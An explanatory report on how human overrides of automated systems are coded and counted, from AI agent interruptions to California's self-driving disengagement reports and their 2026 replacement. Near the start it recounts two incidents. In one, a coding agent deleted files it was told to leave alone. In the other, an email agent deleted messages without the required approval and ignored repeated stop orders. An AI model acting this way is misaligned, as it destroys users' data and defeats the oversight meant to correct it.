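# How Developers Classify Human Overrides of AI Systems in Safety Reports

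## What is a reason code, and what does it decide?

A reason code is the category someone assigns to a human intervention in an automated system to record why it happened. Doctors pick one from a menu when they dismiss a computer's warning about a prescription. Carmakers in California assigned them to the moments when a human took over from a self-driving test car. Companies that build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or an email account, now sort human interruptions of those agents. These codes matter to outsiders because safety figures often depend on them. Before a company can publish how often its system failed, someone has to decide which events to count, and in self-reported data that person usually works for the developer.

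An *intervention* is any human action that stops, corrects, redirects or replaces what an AI system is doing. An *override* is an intervention in which the human's decision replaces the system's. Halting an agent because it is running slowly is only an intervention, but keeping a file that the agent had chosen to delete is also an override. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, makes a similar distinction. It requires that people supervising a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and, separately, that they be able to intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop button. A *failure* occurs when the system does something other than what it should have done, which presupposes that somebody has written down what it should have done. A *codebook* is the written list of reason codes and the rules for applying them.

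People often override systems that have not failed. For decades, banks have used software to score loan applicants and sometimes decided against the score. The US bank regulator FDIC (2007), in its examination manual for credit card lending, calls any such decision an override and lists three common types. An informational override is based on information that the scoring process did not include. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain applications, and an intuitional override rests on judgment. The scoring model may be working as designed in all three cases.

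Much the same is true of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In 7% of them the person already had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the person wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed halfway through. None of these would ordinarily count as a failure. In the largest group, 32%, people stepped in "to provide missing technical context or corrections". This category is harder to interpret because it combines context the user may have left out with corrections of what may be the agent's mistakes.

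Failures also happen without overrides. In September 2026, a coding agent rebuilding a test environment followed shortcuts into a developer's live files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent was Claude Code, and the developer had told it to leave the original files alone, as InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) recounts from the developer's post. The developer learned of the damage when the agent reported it after finishing the job. Nobody had stopped the agent, so a log of human interventions would not include this failure.

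### One stopped deletion, five codes

In an invented case, a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to "clear out what we no longer need" on a shared drive. The agent removes some duplicates, then prepares a command to delete a folder called "Invoices 2019". The bookkeeper sees the command and presses stop before it runs.

A reasonable person could assign any of five codes to this event. The table shows how each code would affect two figures a developer might publish: a count of failures, which under the codebook includes only system errors, and a count of all unplanned interventions.

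| Code | What the coder is asserting | Adds to failures | Adds to unplanned interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error | The agent should have known that a firm keeps its invoices, or should have asked | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear instruction | The request was too vague for anyone to follow safely | 0 | 1 |
| User preference | Deleting the folder was a sensible choice, and the bookkeeper wanted something else | 0 | 1 |
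| Precaution | The bookkeeper was unsure and stopped the agent before any error was evident | 0 | 1 |
| Planned test | The bookkeeper had put the folder there to see what the agent would do | 0 | 0 |

The row for precaution depends on an unstated prediction about whether the agent would have paused for confirmation before running the command. A developer who keeps good logs can sometimes rerun the task and find out, and under a strict codebook some precautions would then be reclassified as system errors. Under a looser one, the code would record what the bookkeeper was thinking at the time, and the developer would not rerun the task. The code for a planned test can also affect the denominator. If the developer removes the whole session from the data, the number of tasks falls along with the number of events.

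### Four decisions in one choice

A person who picks "precaution" from the menu decides four things at once: whether an event occurred, whether it meets the reporting threshold (the test for inclusion in the reported data), what caused it, and how serious it was.

Whether a log shows that an override occurred depends on what the logging software treats as an event. Suppose the bookkeeper had refused the deletion at an approval prompt instead of pressing stop. The folder would be just as safe, but a system that logs only interruptions would miss the refusal. This can distort comparisons between groups of users. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work) and experienced users in around 9%. Its explanation is that new users tend to approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Someone who saw only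 the interruption rates might conclude that the agent served experienced users worse.

Severity can mean the harm that followed or the harm that was likely. The bookkeeper lost nothing, so a coder who rates actual harm will enter zero. One who rates likely harm has to ask whether the invoices were backed up and whether the tax office might still want them.

Cause and threshold are the easiest pair to confuse, because many codebooks use the cause to set the threshold. Reliability engineers do this openly. Documentation for them from the software company PTC defines a "relevant" failure as a verified one that can be expected in normal operational use, and only relevant failures should count in the reliability figure. A verified malfunction under abnormal conditions is excluded. Other thresholds use time instead of cause. An American military specification, in a clause headed *Failure definition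 and scoring criteria*, counts a malfunction as a failure only if the operator cannot fix it within 30 minutes and it has certain listed effects. At least one other military specification sets the limit at two minutes. A fault that takes ten minutes to fix could therefore count as a failure under the two-minute limit but not the 30-minute one, even when everyone agrees on what broke.

A little arithmetic shows why the threshold usually has more effect on a published rate than the cause does. Let E be the number of tasks, let n be the number of events under a given code, and let r be 1 if that code is reportable and 0 if it is not. Then

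rate = (r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + r₃n₃ + …) / E

Moving m events from code 1 to code 2 changes the rate by m(r₂ − r₁)/E, where r is 1 for a reportable code and 0 for an unreportable one, and E is the rate's denominator. The rate stays the same if both codes are reportable or neither is. Making code 1 unreportable removes all n₁ of its events from the count, which lowers the rate by n₁/E.

In a hypothetical month, an agent runs 10,000 tasks and people stop it 200 times. The developer codes 40 of these stops as system error, 60 as unclear instruction, 50 as user preference, 40 as precaution and 10 as planned test. It reports only the first two kinds, so the published rate is 100 events in 10,000 tasks, or 10 per thousand. If the developer later recodes half of the system errors as unclear instructions, the rate stays at 10 per thousand because both codes are reported. If it instead keeps the original codes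 but stops reporting unclear instructions, the rate drops to 4 per thousand, and if it makes both changes, the rate drops to 2 per thousand, even though the agent's behavior is the same in every case.

The last figure is a fair reason not to treat the two decisions as wholly separate. When the threshold depends on the cause, recoding an event can move it across the threshold and change the rate, and a developer who recoded all 60 events one by one would get the same result as one who changed the rule. Even so, a change of threshold is harder for outsiders to detect, because events below the threshold are missing from the published data. An event with a doubtful cause is still there for a sceptical reader to recount under a different heading.

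### Who assigns the code

A real case similar to the invented one shows how differently coders can classify the same override. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it started deleting emails anyway. The exchange, which the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, shows that Yue ordered the agent to stop three times in three minutes and it carried on. She ended up running to the computer that hosted it.

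*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", which sounds like user error. But her technical explanation, which Willison also quotes, points to the software. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier material to make room for more, and her original instruction was lost. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes OpenClaw as a tool she had been testing. A lenient coder might therefore choose "planned test", although the earlier trials had used a separate test inbox.

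The public databases disagree too. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) has an AI-generated label that classifies the event as a malfunction, and as an "AI Incident" because the agent deleted hundreds of emails and caused actual harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The two entries therefore differ even on whether the deletion happened, and the OECD's use of "incident" depends on it having happened.

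None of these coders need have been careless or dishonest. They had different information and different things to lose.

| Who assigns the code | What they know | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The person who intervened | What they saw and feared at the time | Their time, and sometimes embarrassment or blame |
| The developer | Logs, software versions, often the means to rerun the task | The published figure |
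| A regulator | What firms must submit, and how firms compare | Its own credibility, with limited staff |
| An independent panel | The stored record, read with expertise | Its reputation, and its relations with whoever pays |
| Another AI model | The transcript, for as many events as anyone cares to run | Nothing of its own, but its maker may be the developer |

A reason code chosen by the person who intervened can fail to explain the override. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million occasions on which physicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode a computer's medication alert. The entry was "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place, for another 43.3%. Four in five overrides therefore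 had a code that explains nothing, because the doctors were busy and had to get past the menu to prescribe. Some physicians typed a reason of their own, but 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

A more specific menu does not fix this. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) checked coded reasons against patients' charts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Among the overrides that reviewers thought clinically appropriate, doctors had chosen "will monitor as recommended" 121 times and had carried out the monitoring in 43 of those cases. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may not hold for the average doctor. But it does show that readers can take a code for a fact when the doctor was recording an intention or just choosing the quickest way past a dialog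 box.

Panels can go back to the record, as Slight and colleagues did, but this is slow and the record has gaps. Alsaidan and colleagues had two assessors judge 307 of the 4.2 million overrides, and in their pilot they could not open the patient's file for 8% of alerts. Panels also need to measure how often their members agree. Regulators seldom code events themselves. According to the FDIC, bank examiners review a selection of a bank's own validation work rather than validating its scoring model themselves.

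AI models can classify far more interruptions than people can. Claude assigned the reasons in Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, and staff then merged some closely related groups and edited their names. Anthropic's model was therefore classifying why people had interrupted Anthropic's model. Staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. When they could check Claude's answers to a different question, whether a human was involved in an agent's action, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

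American weapons testing offers a precedent for excluding the developer altogether. For major programs, Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from conducting the operational test, except for staff who would also support the system in combat. It also bars a contractor that helped develop the system from any role in setting the criteria for data collection or evaluation. This second rule would cover the codebook, which has the most influence on the results by the arithmetic above.

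### Codes for engineers and codes for the public

Developers keep reason codes mainly to improve the product. "Unclear instruction" sends the bookkeeper's case to the people who design the prompts and confirmation screens, while "system error" sends it to the people who train the model. Neither team much minds if the other would have coded it differently. Banks track exceptions to their lending rules for similar reasons, which the FDIC lists as holding staff to policy, spotting shifts in risk and reconsidering the policy itself. A good codebook for this kind of work is detailed, and developers revise it as they learn. Public evidence, by contrast, requires a few stable categories that mean the same thing next year and at a rival firm. If a team splits "system error" into six finer codes in March and moves two of them under "user settings" in June, debugging may become easier, but the year's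 failure rate may become meaningless. Bank examiners face a similar problem when a lender responds to many exceptions by revising its policy, and the FDIC tells them to assess how the revision affects the bank's risk. It also tells them to look carefully at a bank that reports no exceptions, since its policy may be too general to set clear limits.

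## How did carmakers in California classify the moments when a human took over?

Between 2014 and 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to record their *disengagements*, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode in circumstances that a state regulation defined. Each company sent a yearly summary to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published it. Seven companies filed the first reports, for the period up to November 2015. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog counted 2,704 handovers to human drivers in those reports, but the companies had reached their individual figures in quite different ways.

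### What the rule left open

The regulation, which Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted in full, counted only two situations as disengagements for reporting purposes. In one, the car leaves autonomous mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". In the other, "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to switch the mode off and take immediate manual control. A test driver who took the wheel to park at the end of a shift did not have to report it.

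Companies had to interpret several of these words. Self-driving software continuously checks itself and finds small anomalies, so companies had to decide which ones counted as a "failure". The failure must also be "detected", so the first clause may not cover a car that misjudges a gap in traffic without registering a fault.

The word "requires" left the most room for interpretation. Suppose a test driver sees a cyclist wobble ahead and takes over, when the car might have been about to slow down anyway. This is a precautionary takeover, made out of doubt before any failure is evident. Safe operation probably required it if the test is what a careful driver would have believed at that moment, and the company should then report it. If the test is what would have happened without the takeover, the answer is uncertain because nobody saw what the car would have done next.

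The California DMV gave two incompatible accounts of which disengagements companies had to report. When it adopted the definition, it said it wanted to ensure that manufacturers "are not reporting each common or routine disengagement", a remark that Google's self-driving car company, Waymo (2016), later quoted in its own filing. In 2026, while replacing the rule, the department wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old version had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The wording of the regulation fits the earlier account much better, since a rule covering every deactivation would not have needed the words "failure" and "requires". Given the DMV's conflicting accounts, it is unsurprising that companies set different thresholds.

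*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) points out that the California DMV also had no predefined categories of cause, so researchers who later recoded companies' descriptions each used their own. The rule required a description of the facts that caused each disengagement and gave weather, road surface, construction, emergencies and collisions as examples. The DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), the form that companies filled in, has one row per event and an open box for the description. By 2024 the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* also required companies to use language plain enough for a non-technical reader and to state whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement.

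In the early years, outsiders reported different totals for the same disengagements. For the first report from Delphi, a car parts supplier, ITS International gave a total of around 397 and Consumer Watchdog gave 405. The figure was 511 in another article on Consumer Watchdog's site.

### Google's count, from many thousands to 13

Google's first report, filed in December 2015, covered 424,331 miles of autonomous driving on public roads in California from September 2014 to November 2015. Google's cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times over a year, but Google regarded the vast majority of these switches as routine and left them out. It reported 341 events, including 272 in which the car detected a failure and handed over control. In the other 69, the driver took over and Google judged that safety had required it.

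Google then estimated how many of those 69 takeovers had prevented a collision. Its engineers replayed each one in a simulator without the driver's action, and the car made contact with something in 13 of the replays. They judged that the car would have caused ten of these contacts and another road user the other three. The number of miles driven per event therefore varies greatly depending on which count is used.

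| What Google counted | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All switches out of autonomous mode | Many thousands | Not published |
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Takeovers that safety required | 69 | 6,150 |
| Takeovers followed by contact in simulation | 13 | 32,641 |
| Simulated contacts caused by the car | 10 | 42,433 |

People could reasonably want any of these figures, and the press and campaigners chose among them. Fortune (2016) focused on the simulated contacts, treating them as 13 accidents that the drivers had averted, ten of which would have been Google's fault. The headline of Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes* combined the 272 failures with "13 Near Misses". In a separate statement, Consumer Watchdog cited the 272 and the 69 in asking how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel or brakes.

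Google also sorted the 341 events into nine causes. It took some of the labels from examples in the DMV's rule, but those causes were rare, and most events fell under labels Google wrote itself. The second column of figures comes from Waymo's report for the following year, which covered 635,868 miles.

| Cause given for the disengagement | 2015 report | 2016 report |
|---|---|---|
| Perception discrepancy | 119 | 20 |
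| Software discrepancy | 80 | 51 |
| Unwanted maneuver of the vehicle | 55 | 30 |
| Hardware discrepancy | 39 | 0 |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 23 | 10 |
| Weather conditions | 13 | 1 |
| Incorrect prediction of other road users' behavior | 8 | 6 |
| Construction zone | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency vehicle | 1 | 2 |
| Debris in the roadway | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 341 | 124 |

A perception discrepancy meant the sensors had misread an object, for example by mistaking overhanging branches for an obstacle. An unwanted maneuver meant the car had moved in an undesirable way, such as passing too close to a parked car. The two can easily overlap, as when a car swerves because it has mistaken a branch for an obstacle. The driver experiences an unwanted maneuver, but the engineer who reads the log finds a perception discrepancy. "Software discrepancy" is broader than either. Waymo's list of events for 2016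 includes some in which the car detected the problem and others in which the driver stepped in.

Google reported the 23 events even though it attributed them to reckless road users. It evidently read the rule to mean that safety could require a takeover even when the car was not at fault.

### Replaying the takeover

Google classified its drivers' takeovers by counterfactual simulation, working out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Waymo described the procedure in its 2016 report. Whenever a driver took control, the car automatically saved a record of the circumstances and flagged it for review, and the driver added comments. Engineers then replayed the event in the company's own simulator, which predicted how the car would have continued and how nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would have moved. They could also create thousands of variations with slightly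 different timings, speeds and angles, in case a harmless outcome had been luck. They used this evidence to decide which events had "safety significance". According to Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo reported a driver's takeover only if the car would otherwise have done something unsafe.

There is a good case for replaying takeovers rather than counting them all. Waymo told its drivers to take control if they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic. A count of every takeover would therefore have reflected these instructions as much as the quality of the software. It would also have given the company a reason to make the instructions worse, because the easiest way to lower the count is to tell drivers to wait a little longer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagements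 may also become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even though the system has not changed. Replaying takeovers reduces this problem by filtering out many that came only from nerves, but does not eliminate it, because when a driver trusts the car too much to take over, there is nothing to replay.

The weakness is in predicting what other people would have done. Engineers can find out fairly directly what the car would have decided at the moment of the takeover by running its software again on recorded data. But the real cyclist was then reacting to a car with a human at the wheel, and the simulator has to predict how the cyclist would have reacted to a car still driving itself. If the simulated cyclist brakes sensibly, the simulation shows no collision. Google built the simulator, and its own table attributes eight events in 2015 to the car's wrong predictions about other road users.

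Google discarded far more takeovers than it reported, so small errors in its review could greatly affect the published total of 69. If, for example, drivers had taken over 5,000 times in the period and the review had wrongly dismissed one in every hundred, about 50 events would be missing from that total. Consumer Watchdog asked Google to release videos of the reported incidents and the technical data recorded just before them. This material would have let outsiders check Google's account of the 69 incidents, but not its reasons for leaving out the rest.

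A second objection is that simulated collisions are the wrong thing to look for, since a car that drifts over the center line of an empty road has driven badly even though it hits nothing. But Google also reported takeovers where the replay ended without contact. These made up 56 of the 69, and Google included them because it had found something in the car's behavior that "could be a potential cause of contacts in other environments", as Consumer Watchdog quoted the report. The simulation results alone weren't enough to classify these cases. Engineers had to judge which harmless mistakes might do harm somewhere else, so a stricter or more lenient team could have reported a different number.

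Google used the replays to assess what drivers had prevented, but its report gave no equivalent estimate for the larger group, the 272 detected failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that roughly one in five reported manual takeovers prevented a collision, which matches 13 out of 69, and adds that it is less clear how to compare the automatic ones. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris that he would want to know whether the car could have dealt with such failures safely by itself, for instance by pulling over. If it could, many of the 272 were less dangerous than they look, but otherwise each one depended on a human being ready to take over at once.

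This gap affects how much weight to give the improvement that Waymo announced a year later. Its overall rate fell by 75%, from 0.80 to 0.20 reported disengagements per thousand miles. Detected failures fell from 0.64 to 0.07, which accounts for 0.57 of the total drop of 0.60, and driver takeovers fell from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo counted a failure if the problem might affect safe operation, and gave broken wires and odd sensor readings as examples. It said the car also handed back control many other times because of minor anomalies, which it did not count as failures. The fall may well be real, since engineers can find and fix such faults. But it came almost entirely in the category where Waymo decided how serious an anomaly had to be, and the company did not publish a separate count of the minor ones.

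Simulated contacts also fell, from 13 to nine, while the cars drove 50% more miles. That is one simulated contact every 70,652 miles, more than twice the previous year's distance. If the simulator and the engineers' standards stayed much the same, this is better evidence of improved driving than the headline rate, although nine events are too few for a precise estimate.

### Apple's "important disengagements"

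Apple changed its reporting threshold partway through its first report, so it had no earlier year to compare with. The company began testing in April 2017 and reported nearly everything until June 2018. Over those 24,604 miles, its cars had 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements, a total of 76,557, or about three per mile. From July 2018 it disclosed only what it called "Important Disengagements", and it reported 28 of them over the next 56,135 miles.

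Jamie Waydo, who directed engineering for Apple's autonomous systems, explained the figures in a letter to the DMV that AppleInsider described. Drivers had to take over whenever Apple's system met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as an approaching emergency vehicle, a construction zone or an unexpected object in the road. Bank examiners would recognize many of these as policy overrides, since the driver was following a standing instruction whether or not the car was about to make a mistake. Apple considered its earlier reporting "over-inclusive". It defined an important disengagement as one that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

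This is a persuasive description of the manual takeovers, since a driver who takes the wheel at every set of traffic cones adds many disengagements that reveal little about danger. The software disengagements are harder to dismiss. Apple recorded one when its system detected a problem in its own inputs, outputs or decisions, and it divided them into four groups: the car's controls did not respond properly, the software could not plan a path, it could not locate or track something well enough, or messages between its parts arrived late or not at all. Many of these look like detected failures, and the first clause of California's definition did not require a failure to be dangerous. Apple in effect added that condition, and Waymo had done something similar by counting only failures that might affect safe operation.

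Under the old definition Apple's cars went about a third of a mile between events, and under the new one they went 2,005 miles. That is roughly a 6,200-fold improvement, and no car gets that much better between June and July. Most of the change must come from the definition. How much of it, if any, came from better driving is impossible to work out from the published figures. The overall change is the product of two ratios:

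(all events per mile before July ÷ important events per mile before July) × (important events per mile before July ÷ important events per mile from July)

The first ratio measures the effect of the narrower definition, and the second measures the change in driving, along with any change in where the cars went. Both depend on the rate of important events before July, which the published totals do not include. If one in every 1,000 of the earlier events would have qualified as important, Apple's cars had an important event about every 321 miles, and the later figure represents a sixfold improvement. If the share was one in 6,200, the driving did not change. If it was one in 10,000, the cars had gone about 3,200 miles between important events, and their record afterwards was worse.

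Apple could have settled this by applying the new definition to its old logs, or by publishing the old count alongside the new one for a few months. Its letter referred to an attached report on how it identified disengagements before and after the change, but AppleInsider noted that the attachment was not published. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* reported that the company stopped giving its total number of disengagements in July 2018.

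The day before the DMV released the letter, news coverage put Apple at about 872 disengagements per thousand miles, apparently the worst rate of any company in the state. Apple's rate was more than 3,000 per thousand miles before July (76,557 events) and 0.5 afterward (28 events). The published figure describes neither period, because it combines many events recorded mainly under one definition with many miles driven mainly under the other.

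One company's threshold could distort the statewide figures too. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) reports 159,870 disengagements in California from 2014 to 2018, of which Apple accounted for 48% and Uber for 44%. If Apple had used its later definition from the start, the state's total for those years would have been almost 50% lower.

### Planned tests and Tesla's zero

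California's rule required a company to state whether a disengagement resulted from "a planned test of the autonomous technology", but the company still had to count those disengagements in its total. In the invented case of the bookkeeper, by contrast, coding the event as a planned test removed it from the count.

Bosch, another supplier of car parts, used this label for every disengagement in its first two reports. The first listed 625 in 942 miles, about one every mile and a half, and according to ITS International, Bosch described them all as planned technology tests. The following year it reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles, again all with the same label, according to wattev2buy, a website about electric cars. The label may have been accurate. Engineers testing a single function may turn the system on and off repeatedly, and *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* treats disengagements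 during fault-injection campaigns, in which engineers introduce faults on purpose, as a separate type. If the label was accurate, many of Bosch's events may not have met the state's definition of a disengagement, because no failure had occurred and safety had not required anyone to step in.

In its 2016 report, Waymo answered the same question by saying that all 124 of its disengagements had occurred "during planned testing", apparently meaning only that the whole program was a test. An analyst comparing the two companies would have had no events left from either after excluding planned tests. With those tests included, Bosch's rate was thousands of times higher than Waymo's, but Harris warned that this did not make Waymo's cars 8,000 times safer. By 2024, the state had dropped the question about planned tests from the rule.

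For Tesla, the classification of the whole system was decisive. The company reported no disengagements in its first filing, and a spokesperson declined to say how many miles it had tested, according to Consumer Watchdog's site. In 2016 it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles. Nearly all happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, and Harris suggested that Tesla might have been filming a promotional video. Its later reports are almost empty. Tesla has logged only 562 test miles in California since 2016 and none since 2019, according to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026).

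Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving on California's roads and can take over from it at any time, but the reports include none of those takeovers. The 2014 regulation excluded cars whose driver-assistance systems cannot drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring them. The DMV now defines the boundary using a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2 a human has to supervise the car at all times, and at Level 3 the car can drive itself under certain conditions but may prompt the human to take over. Companies do not have to report tests of systems below Level 3. Goytia notes that state regulators and Tesla, in its own disclosures, both treat Full Self-Driving as less than fully autonomous.

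In July 2025, Tesla launched what it called a "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area. A human driver sits in each car and uses Full Self-Driving, so the state classifies the service as a chauffeur operation. If that driver grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist, Tesla has no disengagement to report, even though a Waymo test driver who did the same thing would create one. Nothing here indicates that Tesla broke the reporting rule. However, a company that logs no test miles makes no progress toward a permit for driverless cars. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that Tesla had done nothing in 2025 to obtain one, although Elon Musk, its chief executive, had repeatedly said that a driverless service in the state was months away.

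Tesla's recent reports list zero events and zero miles, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of events per mile or to judge how well its system works.

### The last annual figures

The final set of annual disengagement data came out on February 20, 2026. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reported that companies with testing permits covered more than nine million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. That total excludes commercial services, because companies do not have to report disengagements for cars they operate under a deployment permit. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gave the results for three of the companies.

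| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used these figures to argue that Nuro, whose technology Uber planned to use in its robotaxis, was not ready for the public. When it released the data, the DMV had cautioned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Taken at face value, the table would also mean that Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's. They may be, but the same result could come from easier routes, different instructions to test drivers or a stricter view of when safety "requires" a takeover.

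Consumer Watchdog also compared Nuro's results across years, which avoids some of these problems. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, a drop large enough to need an explanation. But as Apple's report showed, one company's figures are comparable over time only if it has kept the same threshold, and the DMV's form had no field requiring companies to state their threshold.

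## Why did California drop disengagement reports, and what replaced them?

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles and ended disengagement reporting. Companies must now report to the DMV each month on takeovers that followed a failure of the car's systems. Other reports cover hard braking and driverless cars stuck in traffic. A year earlier, the DMV had planned to keep disengagement reports and make them much broader, but it dropped that plan after the industry objected. The change matters most for precautionary takeovers, which were already the hardest to classify.

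### The draft of April 2025

The California DMV opened its draft for comment on April 25, 2025. Companies would have reported disengagements every month instead of every year, and would have had to include those they later judged unnecessary after running a simulation. Waymo could no longer have used its replays to decide which takeovers to report.

For cars with a test driver, the draft had four categories of disengagement:

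- The system detected anomalous behavior of its own, and autonomous mode ended.
- The test driver ended autonomous mode because the driver thought it appropriate.
- Autonomous mode ended so that the car would not operate outside the conditions it was designed for.
- The system carried out a fallback maneuver to bring the car to a stable stop.

A takeover on a hunch would have fallen into the second category, without anyone having to show that safety required it. All four categories were reportable, so a company could not have lowered its total by moving an event from one to another.

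The draft still let companies omit disengagements that they expected as part of a planned test, and those that occurred when a car reached the geographic boundary of its permitted conditions. The first exception could have been a large one, because a company that used the planned-test label as freely as Bosch had might have reported nothing.

### Why the DMV changed its mind

The California DMV later wrote that companies were "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". They argued that test drivers often switch off autonomous mode for routine or discretionary reasons, so a count of disengagements has little to do with safety. They also said that reporting every disengagement would take a lot of work. Apple's early figures of about three events per mile lend some support to both complaints, since few readers could have picked out the dangerous ones.

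The DMV accepted the argument. In December 2025 it published a revision that replaced disengagements with "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures". According to DMV documents from that month, commenters supported the new measure. The DMV kept the change after another round of comments in early 2026.

The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching for hazards, but not choosing where to go. A *system failure*, for short, is a malfunction in the driving system or another part of the vehicle that stops the system from doing this work reliably. The definition in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of the rules, also covers situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". A dead camera would normally qualify. It is less clear whether a car has malfunctioned if it misjudges a cyclist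 while all its parts are working.

The DMV said it made the switch because disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on system performance that excluded what it called "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". "Conservative safety practices" plainly refers to precautionary takeovers.

The industry was right that a raw count of takeovers is a poor measure of danger, but the DMV could have dealt with this by keeping the draft's four categories and publishing a separate total for each. Readers who thought drivers' hunches were uninformative could have ignored the second category. Under the rule the DMV adopted, companies leave that category out of the monthly reports.

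The switch also made earlier and later figures hard to compare, as Apple's change of definition had in 2018. To tell whether Nuro has recovered from its poor results in 2025, readers will have to compare disengagements with system failures. The DMV could have avoided this by having companies file both counts for a few months.

### Did the old rule cover precautionary takeovers?

Part of the DMV's case depends on its claim that the old rule covered even precautionary and routine takeovers. That claim contradicts the purpose the DMV gave when it wrote the rule, and the department's own documents from 2025 also count against it. In April of that year, the DMV said its amendment would get companies to report takeovers that simulations had shown to be unnecessary. There would have been little need for the amendment if companies already had to report every deactivation.

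The claim describes the April 2025 draft much more accurately, since that draft would have covered any takeover a driver thought appropriate. It may also describe what some companies, such as Apple at first, did in practice. The old data therefore included precautionary takeovers, in unknown numbers that varied by company.

The old rule was already fairly narrow, which affects how strong the DMV's argument is. If the rule had required companies to report every routine deactivation, the obvious remedy would have been to narrow it. Its main defect was that each company decided for itself how narrowly to interpret it, and a new definition fixes that only if it leaves companies less to decide.

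### What companies report now

The California DMV requires companies to report each time a test driver took over "in response to" a system failure. The report is due around the middle of the following month, and a company with no failures has to say so. Companies must report every such failure, whatever their simulations predict would probably have happened, a requirement the DMV kept from the April 2025 draft. A separate monthly report gives the miles each car drove in autonomous mode, so outsiders with both reports could still calculate failures per mile.

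Each entry gives the date, time and coordinates of the event and its underlying causes. The form for these entries, the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, has nine numbered codes:

| Code | Cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Software issue |
| 2 | Hardware issue |
| 3 | Actions of other road users |
| 4 | Weather conditions |
| 5 | Road surface or traffic conditions |
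| 6 | Construction |
| 7 | Loss of communication |
| 8 | Other emergencies |
| 9 | Collisions |

A common list makes it easier to compare companies, which previously wrote their own labels, but the list is coarse. In 2015, Google used four labels, for faults in perception, software, maneuvers and prediction, to classify 262 of its 341 events, and most of those would now probably get code 1. The instructions also call for a description that a non-technical person could follow, but the form puts it in the same column as the codes, so companies may differ in how much they write.

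Companies enter every code that applies and have no way to mark the main cause. If a car has trouble at roadworks, one company might enter codes 1 and 6 while another enters only 6. A reader counting software issues (code 1) would include the first company's event but miss the second's.

Several of the codes don't fit the new definition well. Weather, road surface, construction, emergencies and collisions all come from the old rule's examples of what might lead to a disengagement. They made sense there because a driver might have to take over in a snowstorm even if the car was working perfectly. A system failure, however, requires a malfunction, which a reckless driver nearby does not usually cause. A company that goes by the list of codes may therefore report more events than one that reads the definition strictly. The new form, like the old one, has no field where a company must explain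 how it decided which events to report.

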